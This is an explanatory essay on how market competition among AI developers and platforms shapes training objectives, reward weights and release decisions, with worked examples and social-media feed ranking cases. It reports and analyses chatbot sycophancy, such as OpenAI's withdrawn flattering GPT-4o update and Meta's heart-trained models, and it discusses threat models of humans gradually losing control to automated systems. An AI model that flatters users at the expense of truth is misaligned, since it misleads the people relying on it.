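# How market pressure on developers shapes what AI systems are trained to do

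## How a chatbot's training objective is set

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text a few characters at a time by predicting what comes next. The company that builds the model shapes its behavior through training rather than line-by-line programming. The company's staff choose the text the model learns from, which answers earn high scores and which version the public gets. The *training objective* is whatever this process rewards, whether or not anyone wrote it down as a goal.

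Those staff work for firms that compete for users, revenue and investment. How much choice does that competition leave the firms over what their chatbots learn to do? Could a firm that disliked the behaviour that sells train for something else and stay in business?

### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with *pretraining*, which adjusts the model step by step to predict each next piece of text in a very large collection. The developer picks the text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with that model, the data for GPT-5 included material from the public internet, from partner organisations, and from users, trainers and researchers, who provided or generated it. The choice of text affects how a model behaves as well as what it knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) traces improvements in that model's behaviour to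 points in training ranging from the make-up of the pretraining data to the much later grading of answers.

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

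The further training, called *post-training*, gives a model its manner, values and limits. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them word by word. Then comes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own answers and the training process scores each one as a whole. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. Most conversational answers can't be checked this way, so developers train a second model on human preferences and use its scores. Lambert calls that score "at best a proxy objective", meaning a stand-in for what people want. A model can become very good at earning high scores without necessarily giving people what they want.

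Another of Lambert's examples shows how much is left to taste. A user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests one practice run and a rest. The advice is nearly the same, but somebody has to decide which reply scores higher, and that decision affects every user. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality cannot suit them all.

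### Reward signals and their weights

OpenAI described its post-training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, a few days after the company withdrew an update that flattered users. OpenAI takes a pretrained model, fine-tunes it on ideal answers from people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes responses to a prompt. The training process rates them according to a set of *reward signals* and adjusts the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

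The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of one common form of this adjustment. A model answers the same mathematics problem four times, and a checking program scores the answers 1.0, 0, 0.5 and 1.0. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.41. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and +0.91. Training then makes the answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. The answer that scored 0.5 becomes less likely because two others scored higher. Training therefore favors answers that do better than the alternatives on whatever measure is in use.

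Usually there are several measures at once. OpenAI's post contains no formula, but the standard way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ

Each r is the score from one signal, each w is the weight that the developer gives it, and R is the total that training pushes upward. In an invented example with two signals, accuracy and user approval, a candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of 0.2, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.96 to 0.88. If the weight on approval rises to 0.5, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.15 to 1.05. The order changes when the weight on approval passes one third. The same calculation works for other scores and weights. In this example, changing one weight makes training favor the flattering answer, even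 though the developer didn't set out to reward flattery.

People choose both the signals and their weights. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave) and liked by users. It called finding the right set of signals "a difficult question". For models that reason at length before answering, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula that adds credit for the right answer, sound intermediate steps and clear format, and subtracts penalties for unsafe content and length. The length penalty is meant to limit computing costs, but it can discourage reasoning that the problem needs.

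Developers don't have to use a weighted sum. For GPT-5's safety training, OpenAI researchers multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A perfectly helpful but plainly dangerous answer scores 0 under this method, whereas a sum with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety would give it 0.7.

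People also decide what the graders look for. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) described a chatbot that OpenAI periodically retrains to match an updated specification of its behaviour. The researchers broke the specification into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a refusal includes a short apology or passes judgement on the user. A language model estimated whether each statement was true of an answer, and a weighted sum of the estimates went into the total reward. The researchers used this method partly because human raters bring their own habits. In one experiment, some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Mu and colleagues assumed that the "relevant stakeholders" had already settled the policy, and did not cover how it was decided.

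### Choosing what to release

Training produces candidate models, and in the *release decision* the developer chooses which one, if any, to make public. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. For each update, staff tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and ran a series of checks on it.

In *offline evaluations*, OpenAI runs the candidate on fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treats the results as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff also talk to the model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", to catch what automated tests miss. *Safety evaluations* can block a launch, but in the spring of 2025 the ones that could do so mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests of hallucination (confident false statements)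 and deception mainly tracked progress. Finally, in an *A/B test*, the company gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use with everyone else's.

Offline and live measurements of the same quality can give different figures. On a fixed set of prompts, OpenAI scored GPT-5's main model at 0.052 for excessive agreeableness, against 0.145 for GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fall was 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

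A developer can change a chatbot after training by editing its *system prompt*, the instructions that come before every conversation. This takes minutes, far less time than retraining, but OpenAI found that it affects a model's behaviour less than post-training does.

No formula turns all these results into a decision. According to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, OpenAI had to look at hundreds of signals before a release. Somebody must decide which signals can stop a launch and what to do when the testers' impressions conflict with the numbers.

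### Where commercial pressure can enter

Discussions of how competition affects these choices often use three terms. *Engagement* is how much people use a product. It rises when someone asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and stays for forty messages about their week. *Retention* is the share of users who come back after a given time. A student who tries a chatbot on Monday and opens it again the following Monday counts towards weekly retention. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, as when a chatbot calls a hopeless business plan brilliant.

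Developers distinguish between engagement and retention, which can diverge. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that ChatGPT was useful, and that it expects satisfied users to subscribe. Returning is reasonable evidence that a spreadsheet is useful, but it is weaker evidence for a product that people confide in, because users who have grown dependent on it also come back.

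Commercial pressure can reach a model's behaviour by three routes.

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary published under OpenAI's title, the software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the company had used the ratings this way, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

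Meta, the owner of Facebook, has published a worked case with the weights included. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, wanted a signal from users of the Meta AI chatbot and considered hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They checked each against retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day rate of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, against 5% for thumbs-up, and the heart became the signal. Retention never entered the reward, but it helped to pick what did. (The link is a correlation: contented people may both leave hearts and come back.)

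The researchers then trained three versions of Meta's Llama model. All three had weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the middle setting and 28% at the highest, from a base of about one message in a thousand. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and safety scores also fell. Answers became bubblier. The version with the highest weight on hearts also began ending conversations unnecessarily, because people tend to leave a heart when they say goodbye. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that was not. Training on approval therefore does not necessarily lengthen conversations, and here it probably shortened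 them. Han and colleagues preferred the middle setting, and wrote that the selection of such signals "often begins with 'vibes'".

Developers can use usage metrics to choose which trained model to release, even if no user rating ever enters training. A team could train ten versions for accuracy alone and release whichever one brings the most people back. If agreeable versions bring more people back, the released models will drift towards agreeableness, although every reward signal was about accuracy. Meta's paper shows that a developer can compare versions this way before users see them. Across ten versions that had not been trained to increase hearts, the predictor's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts once the versions went live. Han and colleagues proposed using the score to hold back releases that would lower the rate of hearts, alongside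 checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. OpenAI's A/B tests had the same role in April 2025, when the company released its update because trial users liked it.

**Firms whose products attract users and money grow, and others imitate them.** This process does not require anyone inside a firm to adjust a reward or read a metric. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), described a cycle in which computing power produces better models, better models bring more users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more computing power. By her figures, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts between 2023 and 2025, and its annualised revenue from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. These figures do not show whether computing capacity drives revenue or the reverse, and a finance chief has reason to present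 growth as self-sustaining. Still, it is hard to dispute that research depends on revenue. In July 2026, when OpenAI's models had more than a billion active users, its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) added feedback to the cycle, in which the company learns from wider use where customers find value, and this helps shape its research. A firm with fewer customers has less money and less feedback to put into its next model. It can lose ground to a rival with a more popular chatbot even if its own staff keep rewarding the answers they think best, and other firms deciding what to build will look at the rival.

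## The argument that market selection sits behind deliberate training

Institutions seem to get their goals through survival, whereas AI systems seem to get theirs through design. A newspaper that has lasted a century has had many editors and owners, and its present aims owe a lot to whichever habits kept it in business. An AI system's developer chooses the data and reward signals before any customer sees the system.

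Developers train AI systems deliberately, but they are also institutions subject to *market selection*, the process by which firms or products that attract customers and money grow, while others shrink, change or close. If only firms with popular chatbots can pay for the next round of training, the need to survive influences developers and, through them, the systems they design. The claim that deliberate training takes place inside market selection is called *nested selection*.

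### The argument in steps

1. A developer needs money from customers or investors to train its next model.
2. The behaviour of its models affects how much money comes in.
3. Developers differ in the behaviour they reward, and each carries most of its methods over from one model to the next.
4. Developers whose models bring in more money grow faster, and other developers copy them.
5. The objectives behind the most widely used models therefore depend on what brings in money, as well as on what developers would like to build.

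The conclusion is vague because "depend on" covers anything from slight influence to complete control. There are at least three versions of it. On the *influence* version, commercial results are among the reasons developers train for one behaviour rather than another. On the *limitation* version, only some objectives bring in enough money to last, and a developer can choose among these but falls behind its competitors if it chooses anything else. On the *determination* version, competition leaves one viable objective, or so few that it makes no difference who chooses, and developers only appear to control what they build.

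If the market influences a restaurant, the owner looks at which dishes sell before rewriting the menu. If it limits her, she can cook what she likes as long as sales cover the rent. If it determined the menu, every restaurant on the street would end up with the same one, whoever owned it. It is easy to find evidence that the market influences a firm and then claim that it determines what the firm does. For example, an internal email about retention figures shows that somebody cared about the figures, but not that the firm would have gone under if nobody had.

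### Selection among firms

Selection requires variation, inheritance and differential survival. Suppose three developers vary in how much weight they give user approval in training, at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Inheritance occurs if each developer keeps its approval weight, graders and rating guidelines when it builds its next model. Differential survival occurs if the developer with the highest weight gains the most users and can spend the most on its next model. After some years, the typical chatbot will become more approval-seeking, even if no developer changes its approval weight.

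Economists worked out this kind of reasoning long before chatbots. Textbooks assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that profit maximisation gives a firm no usable guide when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and nobody knows which will happen. He looked at results instead of motives, arguing that firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led them there.

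Alchian asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller planned anything. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, without any traveller changing course. From outside, the survivors look as if they had adapted to their environment, but in Alchian's phrase the environment "has adopted them".

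One of his examples fits AI companies. In it, wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not cut his workforce in response. They may all be telling the truth, but firms that happened to use less labour still have lower costs, so more of them survive and the average firm ends up with fewer workers relative to its capital. In the same way, developers could sincerely deny training for engagement even if the chatbots with the most users were the ones people found hardest to stop using. A company's account of its motives is therefore weak evidence about market selection.

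Alchian was careful about how much this proves. A firm need only do better than its actual competitors, so it can win even if every firm performs poorly, and no firm can succeed with a product that nobody has tried. Success can also come from luck that looks like skill. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair playing until the early winner's lead is gone. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing. A developer that has led the market for a few years may have found what people want, or it may have been lucky.

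Milton Friedman made a bolder claim three years later. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes the passage in which he argues that a business prospers when its conduct happens to fit the informed pursuit of maximum returns, and otherwise loses resources and survives only with additions from outside. Economists may therefore, on his view, treat firms as if they maximised returns. The review article *Special Issue Introduction* contrasts this with Alchian's much milder view that selection favours firms that are better than their rivals, but not necessarily the best possible. The determination version of the argument needs a claim close to Friedman's, because if a firm only has to beat its rivals, many different objectives may be good enough.

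Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what conditions Friedman's conclusion requires. According to Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization*, these conditions are very strict. Because selection takes time, something about each firm must stay the same while selection operates. For Winter, this was the firm's rules of action, such as a rule for setting prices, rather than the actions themselves. In his model, profitable firms grow and loss-making firms shrink until every survivor earns exactly zero profit. Several rules can then lead to the same action, so firms that follow any of them survive, including firms that never tried to maximise anything. Selection would distinguish between these firms only after a large and lasting change in conditions.

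Two developers might sell equally warm chatbots, one because its managers want return visits and the other because its staff believe that warmth helps people. Their sales could be identical for years. Their different motives would show only when warmth was no longer profitable, or when more extreme warmth became profitable.

Winter had further doubts. New firms with poor rules can keep entering a market and make up much of it. Successful firms also change market conditions as they grow, for example by driving up the price of what they buy, and may then no longer be the most profitable. Edith Penrose, an economist who had criticised Alchian in 1952, pointed out that firms act directly on their environment to make it less uncertain. An AI company that lobbies for a law or teaches customers to expect a certain manner from a chatbot is changing the conditions under which it competes.

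In 1977 the sociologists Hannan and Freeman argued in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* that, because organisations have strong inertia, models of competition and selection are needed in place of the usual models of adaptation. If AI developers were that inert, each would keep its character and the mix would change as some grew and others failed. Developers plainly do change their models, since OpenAI was updating GPT-4o every few months. But how a company earns its money is probably harder to change than how its chatbot talks, so inertia may matter more for the source of the market pressure than for the response to it.

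### Versions about AI

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied a related idea to AI in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that tends to reach the same result whichever people or organisations carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. People at the front and back may swap places several times, and the group still arrives.

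Critch then told several versions of a story about automation. In one, companies adopt software that replaces managers, and in another the software replaces engineers first. Either way, companies that automate slowly fall behind, and automated companies trade more and more with each other until people can no longer control what they produce. Critch compared competitive pressure to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat does with temperature. Reforming one company may therefore achieve little. Similarly, when a group of friends is going to a restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one friend not to go.

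These stories are invented, and they convince mainly readers who already find the pressure realistic, as Critch more or less grants. They also leave a gap, because competition hurts a company for staying loyal to its owners or customers only if loyalty slows it down, and a loyal company could in principle automate as fast as any other. The argument about chatbots has the same gap. If a candid chatbot keeps as many customers as a flattering one, market selection gives developers no reason to drop candour. Critch does not treat such processes as always harmful, and he endorses a proposal for market-like competition among regulators of AI.

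*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to economies, cultures and states. These serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, vote and fight, so human usefulness has helped keep their goals tolerable. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and people could gradually lose influence without any sudden seizure of power. Developers of consumer chatbots still depend on people. Selection among chatbots follows what people pay for and come back to, which may differ from what is good for them.

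### How fast selection works

Suppose two developers start with the same number of users. One gains 1% a month and the other 3%. After t months, the faster developer's share is

1.03ᵗ / (1.03ᵗ + 1.01ᵗ)

After 24 months the slower developer has 1.27 times its original users and the faster one has 2.03 times, giving the faster one about 62% of their combined users. At these rates it would need more than nine years to reach 90%. The slower developer has still grown every month, and its managers can truthfully report growth of 27% over two years.

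Selection between firms is therefore slower than the changes developers make to their models. At the rate of the GPT-4o updates, each company would have released about ten major updates by month 24. A company could learn very little about which behaviour users rewarded from a twelve-point shift in market share that reflects ten updates and everything else that happened in two years.

Most of the pressure has to arrive some other way, most likely through managers who expect to lose users and act before it happens. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024), a book on selection in and among firms, points out that profits and losses go to firms. Somebody inside the firm therefore has to turn them into budgets, targets and launch decisions. Managers cannot wait nine years for a result, so they watch weekly figures and each other.

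In Alchian's account, imitation corresponds to heredity in biology, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. Managers copy successful rivals because they have no clear test of a good decision and know that their position relative to competitors is crucial. Copying also protects them from blame, since a mistake of one's own is "inexcusable" in a way that a shared mistake is not. A product manager who makes a chatbot end its replies with a question, as the market leader's does, has an excuse if it goes badly. Alchian thought that copies would be imperfect and that some of the errors would turn out to be improvements.

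Market pressure acts faster but less accurately when managers anticipate what will sell, because their beliefs may be false. Meta's trial of training on hearts, for example, would have surprised a manager who equated approval with long conversations. Several companies can copy the same mistake, and for a while it will look as if users had demanded it.

Selection can also happen inside one company when it uses A/B tests to choose which updates to release. Suppose that, of twelve small updates made over a year, six happen to make the model slightly more agreeable and six slightly less. If the company released them all without testing, the effects would roughly cancel out. If it releases only the updates that raise retention, it may keep just the six agreeable ones. Each update builds on the last one released, so the small changes add up. This process has variation, inheritance and differential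 survival, the three ingredients of selection.

Per update, A/B tests probably shape a model's behaviour much less than training does, because a yes-or-no launch decision carries at most one bit of information, while reinforcement learning adjusts the model on scores for a very large number of answers. A/B tests can also miss improvements that make things worse at first, a weakness Alchian noticed in trial and error generally. He compared it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but never find the top of the heap, because it would have to go down first. Similarly, a chatbot that users would come to prefer after a month may fail a one-week test.

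### Few firms and few generations

Biological selection works on large populations over many generations, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and most have sold chatbots for just a few years. Among so few companies, a lawsuit or a quarrel between founders can determine which ones survive, so the outcome is weak evidence about anyone's training objective. The *Special Issue Introduction* describes models in which selection favours the wrong firms even in large populations. If luck comes in large, uneven amounts and lasts from one period to the next, the best results increasingly go to lucky firms rather than skilled ones. Large organisations can also outlast stronger competitors because their size protects them.

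The obvious reply is imitation, since a behaviour can spread through an industry without any company closing. The objection therefore counts heavily against the view that bad objectives disappear when their firms fail, but less against the view that managers copy other firms. However, the reply creates a problem for anyone defending determination, because it moves the pressure from an impersonal process to the judgement of particular managers, who can decide not to copy.

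### Slack

*Slack* is a firm's room to act against commercial pressure and still survive. It can come from profits, a subsidy or a loyal owner. Friedman acknowledged that resources added "from the outside" can keep unprofitable businesses alive, but he treated this as a minor qualification. Such support may be normal for AI developers, which raise large sums from investors and in some cases belong to companies with other sources of income.

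Blume and Easley tested the argument formally, in a model where firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. They found that market selection favours firms that maximise profit if their owners are equally patient. Survival depends on one plus the rate of return, multiplied by the owner's *discount factor*, which is the weight the owner puts on the next period compared with this one. For example, an impatient owner with a discount factor of 0.97 and a return of 5% has a product of 0.97 × 1.05 = 1.0185, while a patient owner with a discount factor of 0.99 and a return of 3% has a product of 0.99 × 1.03 = 1.0197. If these figures persist, the patient owner ends up with nearly all the capital, despite earning a lower return every period, because she takes less out of the business.

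Blume and Easley then added investors. If investors disagree about which firms will be profitable, some may keep funding firms that do not maximise profit, and Blume and Easley give examples in which the mistaken investors never run out of money. They judged this version of the selection argument "even less successful" than the one without investors. Such a market could well include a loss-making developer with unusual principles and enthusiastic backers.

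Tokumaru also reports a 1986 simulation by Witt in which firms that maximised profit survived less well than firms that followed adaptive rules. The maximisers operated at almost exactly the right scale for expected demand, so they had no margin when demand changed. Some slack may therefore help a firm survive, as well as giving it freedom.

A developer may have enough slack to survive but too little to stay at the frontier, where most of the interest in developers' choices lies. For example, suppose a developer with $12 billion in reserve gives up $2 billion a year by refusing to train for a profitable behaviour. Its reserves would last six years, but if its next model cost $10 billion, it could no longer pay for that model out of reserves after the first year.

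### Explaining a choice and removing it

Even if commercial pressure fully explains why a developer trained a chatbot to flatter, that does not mean the developer had no choice. A tobacconist sells cigarettes because customers buy them, but he could stop. He might then have to sell something else or move to a smaller shop, which matters in judging him but does not remove the choice.

To show that control is illusory, a defender of determination has to show that if this developer had refused, either it would soon have had to give in, or a competitor would have taken its users and supplied them with the same behaviour. A detailed history of the pressures on the actual decision cannot prove this, because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The tobacconist's customers may well walk to the next shop, but that bears more on how much good his refusal does than on whether he can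 refuse.

It is also unclear which single objective is supposed to survive competition. In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) extended Winter's critique by arguing that it is far from obvious what maximising behaviour means in an evolutionary setting. A chatbot that maximises return visits this month might behave quite differently from one that maximises trust over ten years, and either could reasonably be considered the profitable one. Market selection can therefore determine the objective only if it also determines the time horizon.

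### When competition helps users

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition among developers with the wrong goals can, under one main condition, leave a user as well off as a single developer with exactly the right goals would. This result contrasts with the argument so far, which has treated competition as a threat to good objectives.

In the model, a user must choose an action without knowing everything relevant to it, and several AI providers know more than she does. The user has a score for each action in each possible state of the world. Each provider has different scores, which reflect what it would like the user to do. Every provider commits in advance to a way of conversing, much as a developer fixes a model before releasing it, and the user responds as well as she can to those commitments.

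The condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' scores comes close to the user's own:

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

Here u is the user's score, each U is a provider's score, c is a constant and ε is the permitted error. The weights w are zero or more and add up to at most one. The inequality must hold for every action and state. The user's scores must therefore lie in or near the *convex hull* of the providers' scores, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The convex hull of three points on a map is the triangle between them, and a place in the middle of the triangle can be far from every corner.

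Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. In an illustration with invented numbers, drug A is worth 0.6 to the patient and drug B is worth 0.5. The model from A's maker overrates A and underrates B, scoring them 0.8 and 0.3. The model from B's maker does the reverse, scoring them 0.4 and 0.7. Neither model is trustworthy, but their average scores are 0.6 and 0.5, which match the drugs' values to the patient.

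To see why competition helps here, suppose the providers' conversations left the doctor making worse decisions than she would with full information. Her score would be lower than it could be, and since it is an average of the providers' scores, at least one provider's score would be lower too. That provider would do better by telling her everything. So an arrangement that leaves her misinformed is unstable, provided that a single provider can give her the information she needs. Collina and colleagues extended the result to users who choose imperfectly, and to users who test all the providers and then deal only with the best.

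They also checked whether the condition is realistic. In one test they reworded a prompt 100 times to create 100 slightly different AI judges, which each rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted mix of the judges' ratings matched the original prompt's ratings, which stood in for a human's, much better than the best single judge's ratings did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and opinion surveys.

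The proof is sound as far as I can tell, and the main question is whether developers' biases differ in direction. The errors from rewordings of one prompt probably do, and the biases of rival drug companies certainly do. But commercial pressure may push every AI developer the same way. Suppose a candid answer is worth 0.6 to a user and a flattering one 0.4, and every developer gains an extra 0.3 from flattery because flattered users come back. Each developer then scores the candid answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.7. No mix of these scores puts the candid answer ahead, and no developer gains by being the only one to favor it.

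The theorem therefore offers users the most protection where developers want different things, such as promoting their own products or their owners' politics, and the least where they all earn money from the same weakness in users. It also assumes that the user acts on her real interests. The model leaves out the profit that real developers make from being chosen. That profit could push them towards better products if users choose well and towards flattery if they don't.

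### What each version predicts

The three versions differ most clearly over what would happen if a developer got new leaders with different values, or if buyers across the market started paying for something else.

| Version | New leaders with different values | A change in what earns money | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | The objective may change a great deal | Some training and release decisions change | Commercial results make no difference to those decisions |
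| Limitation | The objective changes within the range that pays; outside it, the firm loses ground or needs slack | The range itself moves | Firms hold objectives outside the range for years at no cost |
| Determination | The old objective soon returns, or a rival supplies it and takes the users | Every firm's objective changes in the same direction | Competitors in the same market keep clearly different objectives for years |

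Determination can be tested only if it has a deadline, so "soon" in the table has to mean something like months or a few model releases. If it means "eventually", a developer could keep an unpopular objective for a decade without contradicting the theory, and a decade of control is not an illusion in any ordinary sense.

The similarity between chatbots is weak evidence for the market selection argument. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, use similar methods and read each other's papers, so their models might resemble each other even without commercial pressure. The models might also converge on a behaviour because it is good for users. In Winter's model, firms can behave alike for different reasons, and their behaviour diverges only when conditions change.

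The more telling evidence comes from developers that give up a popular behaviour on purpose. If the market only influences training, almost any result is possible. If it limits training, the firm should suffer a measurable loss of users or money, which it can choose to bear if it has enough slack. If it determines training, the firm should bring the behaviour back or lose its users to a competitor that offers it, whoever is in charge.

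## Social media feeds trained for engagement

Social media companies were using software to raise engagement long before they had chatbots. Several times they also tried giving up some engagement, and the results became public through leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own announcements. These episodes are evidence of what a company loses when it stops rewarding a popular behaviour, and of how much loss its managers will accept.

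### How a feed ranks posts

A *feed* is the stream of posts a user sees on opening Facebook or X (Twitter until 2023). Users of X write about 400 million posts a day, but each reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, so software has to choose which ones to show. Platforms make most of their money from advertising and want people to stay. That goal is too broad to determine which post to show next, so companies choose posts using actions that software can predict, such as likes and replies.

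For every post a user might see, machine-learning models estimate the probability that the user will like it, reply to it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company sets, adds up the results and sorts the posts by total. Like a chatbot's reward, the total is a weighted sum, but it combines predicted user actions instead of reward signals. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained the method in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, after Twitter became, in 2023, the first major platform to publish its weights.

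X published new weights in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of X's code, reports a weight of −43.2 that month for the probability that a viewer would find a post uninteresting. The table applies these weights to three posts with invented probabilities.

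| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Copied link | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.187 |
| An article on the town's water supply | 8% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.267 |
| An insult to the user's political party | 5% | 2% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.429 |

The insult ranks first because its expected replies alone add 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If staff cut the weight on replies from 5 to 1, the insult falls to last place with 0.029 points, behind the article at 0.227 and the photo at 0.107.

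Companies adjust these weights often, so Twitter stored them separately from the rest of its code. By Mick's reading, the weight of a like on X had risen to 0.708 by December 2026. The formula can also openly serve a company's business plan. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, though Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times the audience.

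### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube, which belongs to Google, at first relied heavily on clicks to choose which videos to recommend. Ranking by clicks favors videos with tempting titles and pictures, whatever the videos are like. Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos to 1,000 people. One has a misleading title, draws 100 clicks and is watched for 20 seconds on average. The other draws 40 clicks and is watched for five minutes on average. The misleading video gets more clicks, but people spend only about 33 minutes watching it in total, compared with 200 minutes for the other.

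In 2012 YouTube began to rank videos by watch time. Views immediately fell by 20%, as Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at the company, recalled on its blog in 2021. Managers accepted this visible loss, but they were still responding to commercial pressure. Longer viewing leaves more room for advertisements, and watch time served the company better than views over a longer period. Managers were soon working towards a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which the site reached in 2016.

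Watch time is also a flawed measure, because people can spend an evening on videos and regret it. Goodrow described surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given.

The surveys may have cost YouTube little or nothing. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using such surveys in ranking can improve retention. If so, a platform can benefit both its users and its shareholders, at least for a while. But survey answers are much rarer than clicks and harder to predict, and rankings still depend mostly on engagement.

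### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and relatives over passive viewing. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published the weights behind the change, from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without comment earned 5, and a substantial comment or message earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to how close the two people interacting were.

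Before those multipliers were applied, a post with 100 likes scored 100 and a post with four long comments scored 120, whether the commenters were congratulating the author or arguing with each other. When Twitter published its own weights, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, noticed the same emphasis on replies and called it "very similar", according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

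The documents also described a motive that Facebook had stressed less in public. Comments and original posts had been declining, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site. With the change, Facebook gave up time spent on viral videos to protect commenting and posting, which managers thought mattered more for its survival.

Publishers and politicians adapted quickly. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the new ranking had pushed the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative. Facebook's data scientists found misinformation and violent content unusually common among reshared posts. They also confirmed that posts drawing the angry emoji were "disproportionately likely" to contain misinformation and toxic content, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*.

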